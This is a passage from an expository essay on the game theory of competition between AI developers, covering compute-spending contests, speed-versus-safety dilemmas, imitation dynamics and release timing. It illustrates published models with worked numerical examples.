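Budgets can still rise a long way. If the market doubles to 200, the equilibrium doubles to 50 units each. When the developers take turns, A raises its purchases from 25 units to 45.7, and B then raises its own to 49.9. Almost all of the increase is a direct response to the bigger prize. A lower price also raises purchases but leaves each developer's spending at V/4. At half the price, each developer buys 50 units instead of 25, which uses up the saving. If *c* is instead the cost of raising each dollar a developer spends, cheaper finance does increase spending in dollars.

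### From scaling laws to contests

Why should market share be proportional to computing? Research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between an AI system's computing and its performance, offers a partial justification and a way to generalise the contest. Suppose capability is *a* times the natural logarithm of computing, and the market compares the two developers through the logistic formula used for Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A's share is then

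1 / (1 + e^(−(a ln x − a ln y))) = xᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ).

This is the same contest with an exponent, *a*. When *a* is 1, a developer with twice its rival's computing gets two thirds of the market. When *a* is 2, it gets four fifths. As *a* grows without limit, the contest becomes winner-take-all.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) infers that if ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of computing, strength follows a power law in computing. The exponent *a* is therefore the Elo points gained from a tenfold increase in computing, divided by 400.

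Board games provide one estimate of the exponent *a*. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found a gain of 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so *a* is 1.25, and a player with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70 percent of the time. The gains stopped as play approached perfection, so the exponent held only over a middle range of compute.

An exponent of exactly 1 gives the lottery contest, which describes competition through repeated independent attempts. If A makes *x* attempts at a task, B makes *y*, and all the attempts come from the same system, the best one is A's with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the resulting 400 points per tenfold increase in computing as a benchmark for AI agents. An agent that gains less is using its extra computing less efficiently than it would by making more independent attempts.

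The straight-line relationship also appears outside two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) ranks agents that each train alone. It compares their scores in the same environment, counts the higher score as a win, and fits the resulting Elo ratings to the logarithm of training compute.

None of these exponents describes market share. The market's exponent could be much larger than the one for head-to-head wins, because customers might all choose a model that is only slightly better. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a developer's market share proportional to its AI capital raised to a power θ, adjusted for price. With equal prices, this is the contest above with θ in place of *a*. A developer that falls behind can also cut its price, which weakens competition on capability.

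Shared technical progress cancels out of the formula. If a new algorithm makes every unit of computing twice as effective for both developers, their ratings rise by the same amount, and their shares and best responses do not change.

### When no spending level can last

With the exponent, A stops buying when

Va s(1 − s)/x = c.

At a tie, *s* is one half, so each developer buys *a*V/(4*c*) units and earns V(2 − *a*)/4 after costs. When the exponent *a* is 2, the two together spend the entire prize and earn nothing. When *a* is above 2, each would lose money at the tie, so each would rather buy nothing.

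No unequal equilibrium replaces the tie. The stopping condition sets each developer's spending at V*as*(1 − *s*), which is the same for both, so developers with equal costs must buy equal amounts. One developer staying out is not an equilibrium either, because if A buys nothing, B cuts its purchases to a token amount, and A then gains by returning. So when *a* exceeds 2, no pair of fixed spending levels is an equilibrium.

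The table shows how the equilibrium changes on the way there, again with V at 100 and *c* at 1.

| Exponent *a* | Each buys | Each keeps | Best response is zero if rival buys more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 60.6 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 52.9 |
| 1.8 | 45 | 5 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The slope at the tie is zero in every row, for the same reason as before, so two developers at an exponent of 1.8 would barely react to each other's small changes, just as they would at 1. But if one of them went from 45 units to 51, the other's best response would be to quit. At exponents below 2, the exit is temporary, because the remaining developer then cuts back and both climb back to the tie. Weak reactions to small changes are poor evidence that a rivalry could withstand a larger one.

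At an exponent of 4, spending never settles. Starting from a rival that buys 1 unit, successive best responses are about 3.3, 8.5, 18, 32, 50 and 69. These six moves would look exactly like an arms race, but the best response to 69 is to buy nothing, and the cycle then restarts, as in Raman and colleagues' leaderboard example.

Equilibria still exist above 2 if developers randomise. In a symmetric equilibrium, each developer chooses at random from infinitely many separate spending levels, which get closer together near zero. It avoids the amounts in between because they are too small to beat a rival that spends heavily and too expensive as a bet that the rival will spend very little. On average, the two developers' combined spending equals the value of the prize. In the winner-take-all limit, each is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100, the value of the market, and their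 combined spending exceeds that value half the time. A developer that cannot predict its rival's finances may face much the same uncertainty even if neither randomises.

### Diminishing returns and the evaluation curve

Raman and colleagues' existence theorem makes precise how fast the returns to investment must diminish. Let *f*(*x*) be the capability that an investment of *x* produces, and σ(*z*) the chance of winning with a capability lead of *z*. For two developers competing on one capability, with costs that rise at a constant or increasing rate, an equilibrium exists if

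σ″(z)/σ′(z) < −f″(x)/f′(x)²

for every investment *x*, even when the left side takes its largest possible value. The left side measures how quickly the reward for improvement grows as a developer improves. It is positive for a developer that is behind, since catching up brings it to the range where small gains win more comparisons. The right side measures how quickly the returns to investment diminish.

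If diminishing returns always dominate, each extra dollar brings in less than the one before, whatever the rival does. A developer's payoff then has a single peak, so its best response doesn't jump as the rival's spending changes. Spending more than the prize is worth never pays off, so sensible spending also has an upper limit. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the reaction curves meet.

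For the logistic comparison, the left side is 1 − 2σ, which approaches 1 for a developer that is far behind. If capability is *a* ln(1 + *x*), where the 1 keeps capability finite at zero investment, the right side is 1/*a* at every level of investment. The theorem therefore requires *a* to be below 1, but the tie remains an equilibrium for *a* up to 2, or very slightly higher because of the added 1.

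The gap arises because the theorem's condition must hold everywhere, even in the worst case, while an equilibrium only needs each developer's choice to be its best one against the rival's actual choice. With an exponent of 1.5 and a rival at the equilibrium level of 37.5 units, a developer that buys 2.5 units gets less than 2 percent of the market and loses about 0.8. It breaks even at 6 units and makes a profit of 12.5 at 37.5 units. The initial dip in profit violates the theorem's condition, but the equilibrium survives because the developer can choose the larger, more profitable purchase. The equilibrium disappears only when the equilibrium profit falls below zero.

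The equilibrium is also unique when the exponent *a* is at most 1. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) considers contests in which prizes are proportional to output and each unit of output costs at least as much as the one before. Such contests always have exactly one equilibrium in definite choices, and a contest with *a* at most 1 fits this description if *xᵃ* counts as output. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) proves that developers who adjust continuously towards their best responses reach this equilibrium quickly.

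Raman and colleagues' theorem covers any number of developers and capabilities. It also allows for different costs, because a developer with higher costs is mathematically equivalent to one that gets less capability from each dollar. The theorem does not establish stability, so they add a separate condition for that, close to Rosen's.

### Unequal costs

Suppose A pays 1 per unit of computing and B pays 2, perhaps because A designs its own chips. With V at 100 and an exponent of 1, A buys 22.2 units and B buys 11.1. Each spends 22.2, but A gets two thirds of the market. Developers with equal budgets can therefore have very different amounts of computing power.

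For unit costs *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, the slopes of the two reaction curves at the equilibrium are

A: (cᴮ − cᴬ)/(2cᴬ)

B: (cᴬ − cᴮ)/(2cᴮ).

Unless the costs are equal, one slope is positive and the other negative (0.5 and −0.25 in the example). If B buys more, the shares move closer to one half, where an extra unit is worth most, so A buys more too. If A buys more, the shares move further apart and B buys less.

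When the developers take turns, the product of the slopes stays above −1 as long as their costs differ by less than a factor of about 5.8, the limit given earlier for two firms of unequal ability. Ghosh and Goldberg construct a complete cycle at a factor of 6.25, where A pays 1 per unit, B pays 0.16, and both start at 25 units. B's best response is 100, which drives A out. B then drops back to 25, the quantity the example assumes for a developer with no rival, and A returns with 25. In their simulations, play converged at every smaller difference in costs, but the slope condition implies that between 5.8 and 6.25 the swings never completely disappear.

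Inequality also lowers the exponent at which the equilibrium disappears. If one developer's unit cost is *k* times the other's, the weaker one breaks even only while

a ≤ 1 + k⁻ᵃ.

If the two developers have equal costs, the equilibrium holds for exponents up to 2. That limit falls to about 1.4 when one developer's costs are twice the other's. At the board-game exponent of 1.25, the equilibrium holds only if one developer's costs are no more than about three times the other's.

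### The price of compute as a shared input

Developers buy much of their computing from the same few suppliers, so a price change can affect both at once. In the lottery contest, doubling the price of computing halves the amount each developer buys but does not change its spending on it, its market share or its profit. A tax on computing would then leave the developers' profits unchanged, provided that both paid it and worse products did not shrink the market.

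Competitive pressure may help explain why companies sometimes ask for rules that bind everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger from a race to artificial general intelligence depends on market structure and resource limits as well as on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

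Whether dearer computing makes AI safer is less obvious, since safety research uses computing too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to the computing spent on it raised to a power β, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so β plays the part of the exponent *a*. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

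(safety computing)^α ÷ (performance)^θ.

Here α measures how well safety scales with computing, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A disaster wipes out the winner's prize and causes a further loss for everyone.

Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher price for computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise leads developers to halve both kinds of computing. Each developer's odds of avoiding disaster then improve by 19 percent if θ is 1.5, but worsen by 16 percent if θ is 0.5. The case for expensive computing as a safety measure therefore depends on capability creating safety problems faster than extra safety computing can solve them.

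Subsidising only one developer has less predictable effects. In the lottery contest, if A's price falls to a tenth of B's, B cuts its purchases from 25 units to about 8. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to certainty, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about losing and can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make matters worse by intensifying the competition. The result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that gains from greater capability even without a rival would have less reason to spend on safety.

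Which developer is safer to subsidise depends on how the two differ, and it is not always the more cautious one. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. That developer competes less hard once it is ahead, and its more worried rival is less inclined to cut corners to catch up. If they differ in how difficult they think safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the one who thinks safety is difficult, provided the disagreement is large enough.

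These are numerical findings rather than theorems. Jensen and colleagues had the simulated developers repeatedly best-respond to each other until their choices stopped changing, and checked each claim at a finite set of parameter values. This method converged well, which suggests that the equilibria it found are stable when developers revise simultaneously. It also means the method would tend to miss unstable equilibria.

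A limited supply of computing also links the developers, because each one's purchases raise the price the other pays. Suppose the price is proportional to their combined purchases and both take this into account. In the lottery contest, the slope at the tie then falls from zero to −0.2, so the developers' choices become mild substitutes, with A buying one unit less for every five extra units B buys. Electricity is another shared constraint. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers who choose a capability level and then a price, and finds that competition makes their capability more sensitive to the amount of renewable power available. In this model, only one developer remains if the market is too small.

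### Models of the investment boom

Some accounts of AI spending leave out the falling side of the hump. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) treats the spending as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking a certain action whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody took it. Goswami argues that heavy investment is that action, because falling behind threatens a firm's existence while overinvesting costs only money.

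In the contest, this is true when the prize is enormous compared with what developers can raise, so the disagreement is about the size of the prize. If V is 1,000 and neither developer can afford more than 25 units, the best response is to buy all 25 whenever the rival buys more than about 0.7. The reaction curve is then almost flat, and spending rises only as fast as investors provide the money. But when V is 100, a developer whose rival buys far more than 25 units should spend less.

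Actual spending gives a rough idea of how large that prize would have to be. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five biggest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double. Five identical firms in a lottery contest together spend 80 percent of the prize, so those totals would correspond to prizes of about $475 billion and $950 billion. In this model, a larger expected market or a more decisive contest could explain the increase, but cheaper chips could not, because they leave total spending unchanged. Wachter and Wachter also use the investment figures to infer how large a productivity boom would justify the spending, and warn that the firms risk bankruptcy if profits do not grow to match.

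*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates how much AI investment is excessive. It models firms competing for a few dominant positions and calibrates the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and about three times that level where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. This fits the logic of a contest, in which nearly all spending beyond a token amount is wasted on moving revenue from one firm to another if the market is a fixed prize. Investment is more useful when it also enlarges the market.

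The paper adds that racing to commit early, financed by debt and by AI firms' investments in one another, makes a bust more likely, and that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. An equilibrium offers little protection against this. Suppose two developers each buy 25 units of computing for a market they expect to be worth 100, and it turns out to be worth 50. Each earns 25, which covers the cost of its computing but leaves nothing for interest. If the exponent is 1.25, each has paid 31.3 and makes a loss, even though both chose their best response to what they knew.

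## A one-time choice between speed and safety

A developer can use its computing power and staff to make its AI more capable or safer, but a rival can pull ahead while the developer is testing. In the simplest models of this trade-off, each developer chooses once between developing fast and developing carefully, without seeing the other's choice.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking at most important tasks. The same arithmetic applies to companies. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both developers are fast or both are careful, they are equally likely to come first, so each expects 60. If only one is fast, suppose it comes first three times out of four. It then expects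 80, and its careful rival expects 40. If either is fast, each developer also bears the full expected harm from a catastrophe, *c*.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If *c* is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **A fast** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

A earns more by being fast whatever B does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if B is careful, and 50 rather than 30 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, both developers are fast and each earns 50, although each would earn 60 if both were careful.

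If *c* is 25, the payoffs change.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 60, 60 | 15, 55 |
| **A fast** | 55, 15 | 35, 35 |

Each developer now does best by being careful if its rival is careful, but still does best by being fast if its rival is fast. There are two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both fast, and both developers prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. It is a kind of coordination game, in which the players need to settle on the same equilibrium.

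Let G be what a developer gains by being the only fast one, before counting the harm. Here G is 20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than *c* and a stag hunt if G is less than *c*.

### How much trust care requires

Suppose A thinks that B will be careful with probability *q*. In the second table, care earns A an expected 60*q* + 15(1 − *q*), and speed earns it 55*q* + 35(1 − *q*). Care is the better choice if *q* is above 80 percent. In general, care is the best response if

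q > G/c.

A careful developer gives up *G* whatever its rival does, but it prevents the harm, *c*, only if the rival is also careful, which happens with probability *q*. Being careful is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *G*/*c*. With *G* at 20, if *c* rises to 50, A needs only 40 percent confidence that its rival will be careful. If *c* is below 20, the ratio is above 1 and no amount of confidence is enough.

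Small differences in confidence around the threshold can lead to opposite outcomes. Both developers choose care if each starts out 85 percent confident that the other will, but both race if each starts at 75 percent. Either way, each sees its trust or suspicion confirmed. Both outcomes are stable because, when confidence is near 100 percent or near zero, a small change in it does not alter either developer's choice.

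In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) warns against inferring which game developers are in from how they behave. Their going fast does not show that it is in their interest, because two developers who distrust each other will go fast in a stag hunt just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

The two games would play out differently if A could choose first and B could see the choice. In the stag hunt, A would choose care and B's best response would be care too, which solves the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would respond to care by racing, for a payoff of 70. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but disputes its payoffs, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. That is a strong reason to hold back in a stag hunt, but a weaker one in a single-round prisoner's dilemma,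 where a self-interested opponent races anyway.

### One game under two titles

The 2026 forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* appears to directly contradict Abraham and colleagues. It models two sides that each choose to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. If both pause, neither gains or loses anything. A side that builds alone always wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *p*, in which case each side loses D. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the loser loses W.

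This is the same game as before, with G equal to (1 − *p*)W and *c* equal to *pD*. It becomes a stag hunt when

p > W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10 percent chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear restraint is no model for AGI. He reasoned that a state can build a bomb without using it, but people worried about safety think building AGI already amounts to using it, so restraint would need a chance of disaster well above one half. According to the essay, the threshold is that high only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

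Abraham and colleagues describe both cases and say that which one applies depends on whether the gain from coming first exceeds the shared risk. The disagreement is therefore about the size of *c*. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, or who puts an enormous value on winning, can consistently argue that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of the essay pointed out that some leaders may hope superintelligence will spare them ageing and death, which would make winning worth a great deal to them.

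Just past the line where the game becomes a stag hunt, restraint is still difficult because each side must be nearly certain that the other will hold back too. A greater fear of losing raises the confidence that a pause requires, although, as the essay notes, it never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, disaster is assumed to be nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed if losing costs W | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as disaster |
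|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat losing as equal to disaster. They start from premises that advocates of racing hold and conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, losing control of the system would threaten even a superpower, and whoever commanded it could overwhelm their own country's democracy. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

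In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 percent confident that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because the two equilibria differ so much in value. But the required confidence also depends on the payoff from racing alone. If a lone racer received 9.9 instead of 2, the equilibria would still be worth 10 and 1, but the required confidence would rise to about 91 percent. The low figure comes from assuming that racing alone is almost as dangerous as racing together.

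Another example in the same paper implies a much higher figure. The United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards both outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Given a 10 percent risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, so the case for cooperating when trust is modest depends heavily on how likely those two dangers are.

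*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Here too, whether restraint is possible depends on how large the common danger is compared with what each side can win.

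### Restraint until AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful than Root about repetition. In a second version of their model, the countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives, which happens with probability *h* per period. Each threatens to race permanently if the other ever does. If speed makes no difference to what the countries earn in the meantime, their condition for restraint reduces to

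c > hG.

With *c* at 10 and G at 20, this holds as long as *h* is below one half, although the same values gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries decided only once. A country that abandons restraint has an advantage for one period before its rival catches up, but it bears the risk of a hastily developed AGI from then on. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development also earns more along the way, and harder if early releases bring in more money.

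The threat works only if each side notices a breach and has time to respond. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that verification becomes less effective as rivals come to believe AGI is near, because little time remains for punishment. In the condition above, *h* then approaches 1 and the game becomes a single decision again.

### Whether a second racer adds danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that one fast developer causes the whole harm and a second adds nothing. The essay makes the same assumption by supposing that only the winner's AI matters. In both models, a developer facing a fast rival gains no safety by holding back, so speed is always its best response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar effect in decisions about when to deploy AGI. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out, so even a very large risk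 does not deter anyone. In the tables above, however, the harm cancels out only when the rival is fast, and the full harm counts against choosing speed when the rival is careful.

Suppose instead that the first fast developer causes a harm of 25 and the second adds another 25. If both are fast, each gets 10, but either could get 15 by slowing down alone. Slowing down is now the best response whatever the other developer does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. The essay's writer accepts a version of this point in the discussion below it. If a loser's AI could also cause disaster, pausing would be the only equilibrium in the upper part of the risk range.

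A close race might also be more dangerous than a one-sided one. If the first fast developer adds 10 and the second a further 25, the payoffs are these:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **A fast** | 70, 30 | 25, 25 |

In a game of chicken, each developer wants to race if the other is careful and to be careful if the other races. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one developer races while the other is careful. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it requires that being careful improve a developer's odds of finishing first. They also say that their game would change if racing caused a harm that grew with the number of racers. Such a harm is enough to produce chicken. The two developers' speeds are strategic complements if the first racer adds more harm than the second, and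 strategic substitutes if the second adds more.

### Dividing a budget

Real developers can mix speed and safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between the two. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a similar trade-off a decade earlier.

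A simplified version, with formulas chosen for ease of calculation rather than taken from the paper, reproduces its main results. A and B have equal budgets. A puts a share *a* of its budget into speed and the rest into safety, and B puts in a share *b*. A reaches AGI first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The chance that a developer's AGI causes disaster equals the share of its budget that went into speed. A safe win is worth V to the winner, and a disaster costs both developers D, whoever causes it. A's expected payoff is then

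[a(1 − a)V − (a² + b²)D] / (a + b),

and its best response is

a = √(b² + (Vb + Db²)/(V + D)) − b.

The curves cross where both developers put

V/(3V + 2D)

of their budgets into speed. If V and D are both 100, that is 20 percent. Disaster has a 20 percent chance, and each developer expects a payoff of 20. If both put only 10 percent into speed, each would expect 35, but the best response to a rival at 10 percent is 15.5 percent.

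The slope of each reaction curve at the equilibrium is about 0.4, so the two developers' speeds are complements and the equilibrium is stable. One developer can therefore slow the other by slowing down itself. If A commits to 10 percent and B responds with 15.5, A expects 22 and B expects 38, and both gain. UChicago Harris reports that firms in the full model can also both gain when one credibly commits to caution. In this example, most of the benefit goes to the firm that did not commit, so each would rather the other went first. A government project that put safety first could also lead private firms to slow down.

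### More firms and the critical market size

With *n* identical firms, the share of each budget that goes into speed becomes

(n − 1)V / ((2n − 1)V + nD).

The table keeps V and D at 100.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm benefits from speed only when it wins a race that a rival would otherwise have won. One of two equal firms would win half the time anyway, but one of ten would win only a tenth of the time, so it has more to gain from going faster. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share therefore goes into speed, which raises the risk of disaster.

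They also identify a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it, they race although AGI has negative expected value for them. In the simplified version, the expected payoff is negative if

n > 2 + V/D.

When V and D are equal, the critical number is three. With four firms, each expects to lose 9, but a firm that dropped out while the others carried on unchanged would expect to lose 27, because it could no longer win and would still suffer any disaster. Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, gave UChicago Harris the same explanation, saying that firms race because others are racing and that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they raced.

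In this version, two developers are always below the critical number, but only because enough caution can remove all the danger. If some risk remains even when a developer spends everything on safety, and V and D are both 100, two developers expect a loss from AGI once that remaining risk exceeds one in six. They still put 20 percent into speed, as they would without the remaining risk, because neither can reduce it and, if one slowed down, the other would still reach AGI.

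Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but that they lower the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical market size and raise it when the number is above. In the simplified version, this reversal occurs once firms value earlier gains and losses more than later ones. As budgets grow from very small to very large, the share spent on speed falls from 25 towards 20 percent with two firms, and rises from 25 towards 29 percent with five. Two firms expect to gain from AGI, and with more resources they can reach it soon while taking fewer risks. Five firms expect to lose from it, and because larger budgets bring a rival's AGI closer, each becomes more willing to take risks to get there first. A limit on computing could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market but increase it in a market of two.

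### Strategies that spread by imitation

In the models so far, developers know their payoffs and choose deliberately. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who meet in races and tend to copy strategies that have earned more. They sometimes copy one that has earned less, and occasionally try one at random. Some developers always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

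A developer that skips precautions works *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. If the final prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, and we count what each of two safe developers earns per unit of time as 1, the payoffs per unit of time are roughly as follows.

| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
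| **Unsafe** | 2s(1 − r) | s(1 − r) |

When *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, developers as a group do better if they all develop safely. Han and colleagues show that imitation favours safety only when *r* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). For developers who gain 50 percent in speed by cutting corners, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *r* is between the two thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though safety would be better for everyone.

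That range contains both games from the start of this section. Up to a risk of 67 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 percent, it is a stag hunt. Everyone choosing safety is then an equilibrium that no deliberate player would want to leave, but the population still mostly ends up unsafe.

This is because Han and colleagues measure stability by how much of the time the population spends in each state over the long run. Random experiments and copying errors keep disturbing the population, so it never settles permanently. At a risk of 70 percent, being safe pays better only if more than about 82 percent of the others are safe. In a population of 100, about 18 accidental switches are enough to turn universal safety into a race, while turning a race back into universal safety takes about 82. Because leaving universal safety takes fewer accidents than returning to it, the population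 spends most of its time racing, even though universal safety can survive any small disturbance.

Han and colleagues find that the pattern holds for larger races and for setbacks that affect every participant. But when the final prize is far away and most income comes from ordinary progress, safe and conditional strategies usually prevail, sometimes even where more risk-taking would leave everyone better off. Blanket safety rules could do harm in such cases, so a regulator would need to know how close the developers are to the prize.

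With only two developers, imitation can undo an equilibrium that best responses would restore. Suppose both are safe, the risk is 70 percent, and A cuts corners by mistake. A's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9, while B's falls from 1 to 0. If A reconsiders before B reacts, its best response is to be safe again. But if each developer copies whichever is earning more, A keeps cutting corners and B starts to as well. Both then earn 0.45, and because their payoffs are equal, imitation gives neither a reason to switch back.

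## Choosing when to release

A developer that has chosen to be careful can still cut its testing short, because every week it decides again whether to release its system or keep working on it. More work makes the system better or safer but gives the rival time to reach the market first. Release here is the moment a system starts to earn money, cause harm and be visible to rivals. The developer may have had the capability internally for some time before then, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes this gap in its model.

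### How a release date unravels

Preemption means acting early to move before a rival. Suppose a system's quality after *t* years of development is 1 − e^(−t), as a share of its maximum. The market is worth 100 times that quality, less about 22 percent for each year of delay. The first developer to release gets 60 percent of the market for good, and the second gets 40 percent. These formulas come from Qi's (2026) *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*.

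| Month of first release | First developer earns | Second developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| 6.3 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 9 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| 12 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| 19 | 32.1 | 21.4 |

The second developer to release earns the same in every row. Once its rival has released, it has no reason to hurry, so it waits until month 19, when further improvement stops being worth the delay.

If both developers planned to release in month 19 and split the market equally, each would earn 26.7. But A could release a day earlier and earn 32.1. B can work this out and plan to release a day before that, and so on. They stop moving their plans earlier a little after month 6, when going first earns no more than going second. One developer releases then, at 41 percent of full quality instead of 80, the other waits until month 19, and each earns 21.4. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) proved in *Preemption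 and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of preemption equalises two firms' earnings, though the result does not always hold for more than two firms. The first release comes earlier when the reward for going first is larger. For example, if the first developer gets 70 percent of the market, it releases a little after month 3.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that late adoption by both firms can be an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. That cannot happen in the example, because even a one-day lead raises a developer's share from 50 to 60 percent. If a one-day lead brought in only one extra day of customers, and the rival could follow immediately, a developer would gain very little by releasing first.

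A minimum quality standard can stop the unravelling. If no system may go on sale below 80 percent quality, both developers release in month 19 and earn 26.7 each, so the rule leaves both better off. Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire if developers had to freeze their systems during it, because they would freeze them earlier to keep the same release date. This doesn't follow from the model's payoffs. A common delay shrinks the earnings from going first and second by the same proportion, so the developers freeze their systems when they would otherwise have released them, and release them later at the same quality.

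### Testing, or letting the rival find out

In the example, the developers know how good their systems are. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies developers who do not know whether their systems are safe. Its model has two periods. A developer that releases in the first period learns by the end of that period whether its system is safe, and withdraws it if it is not. A developer that waits runs a private test, which never flags a safe system as unsafe but misses some unsafe ones. The two systems' risks are correlated because developers build them in similar ways. If only one developer releases early and its system proves safe, that developer keeps more than half the market when the other releases.

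Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period for a developer with the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs its developer 100 in liability. Two developers in the same market share both the earnings and the liability. A system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, so a developer that releases alone loses 10 on average in the first period (45 − 55). Releasing early can still be profitable because it reveals whether the system is safe and secures a larger market share later.

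The first case is perfect correlation, where the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems, and if only one developer releases early, it keeps 60 percent of the market.

If both release early, each bears an expected loss of 5, half of the first period's total. They then have a 45 percent chance of earning 50 each, an expected gain of 22.5, so each expects to net 17.5.

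If only A releases early, it bears the whole loss of 10 and has a 45 percent chance of earning 60, so its expected payoff is 17. B takes no risk because it releases only if A's system has proved safe. That gives B a 45 percent chance of earning 40, for an expected payoff of 18.

If neither releases early, both rely on their tests. They again have a 45 percent chance of earning 50 each, but unsafe systems that pass the tests reduce each developer's payoff by 14 on average, leaving each with an expected payoff of 8.5.

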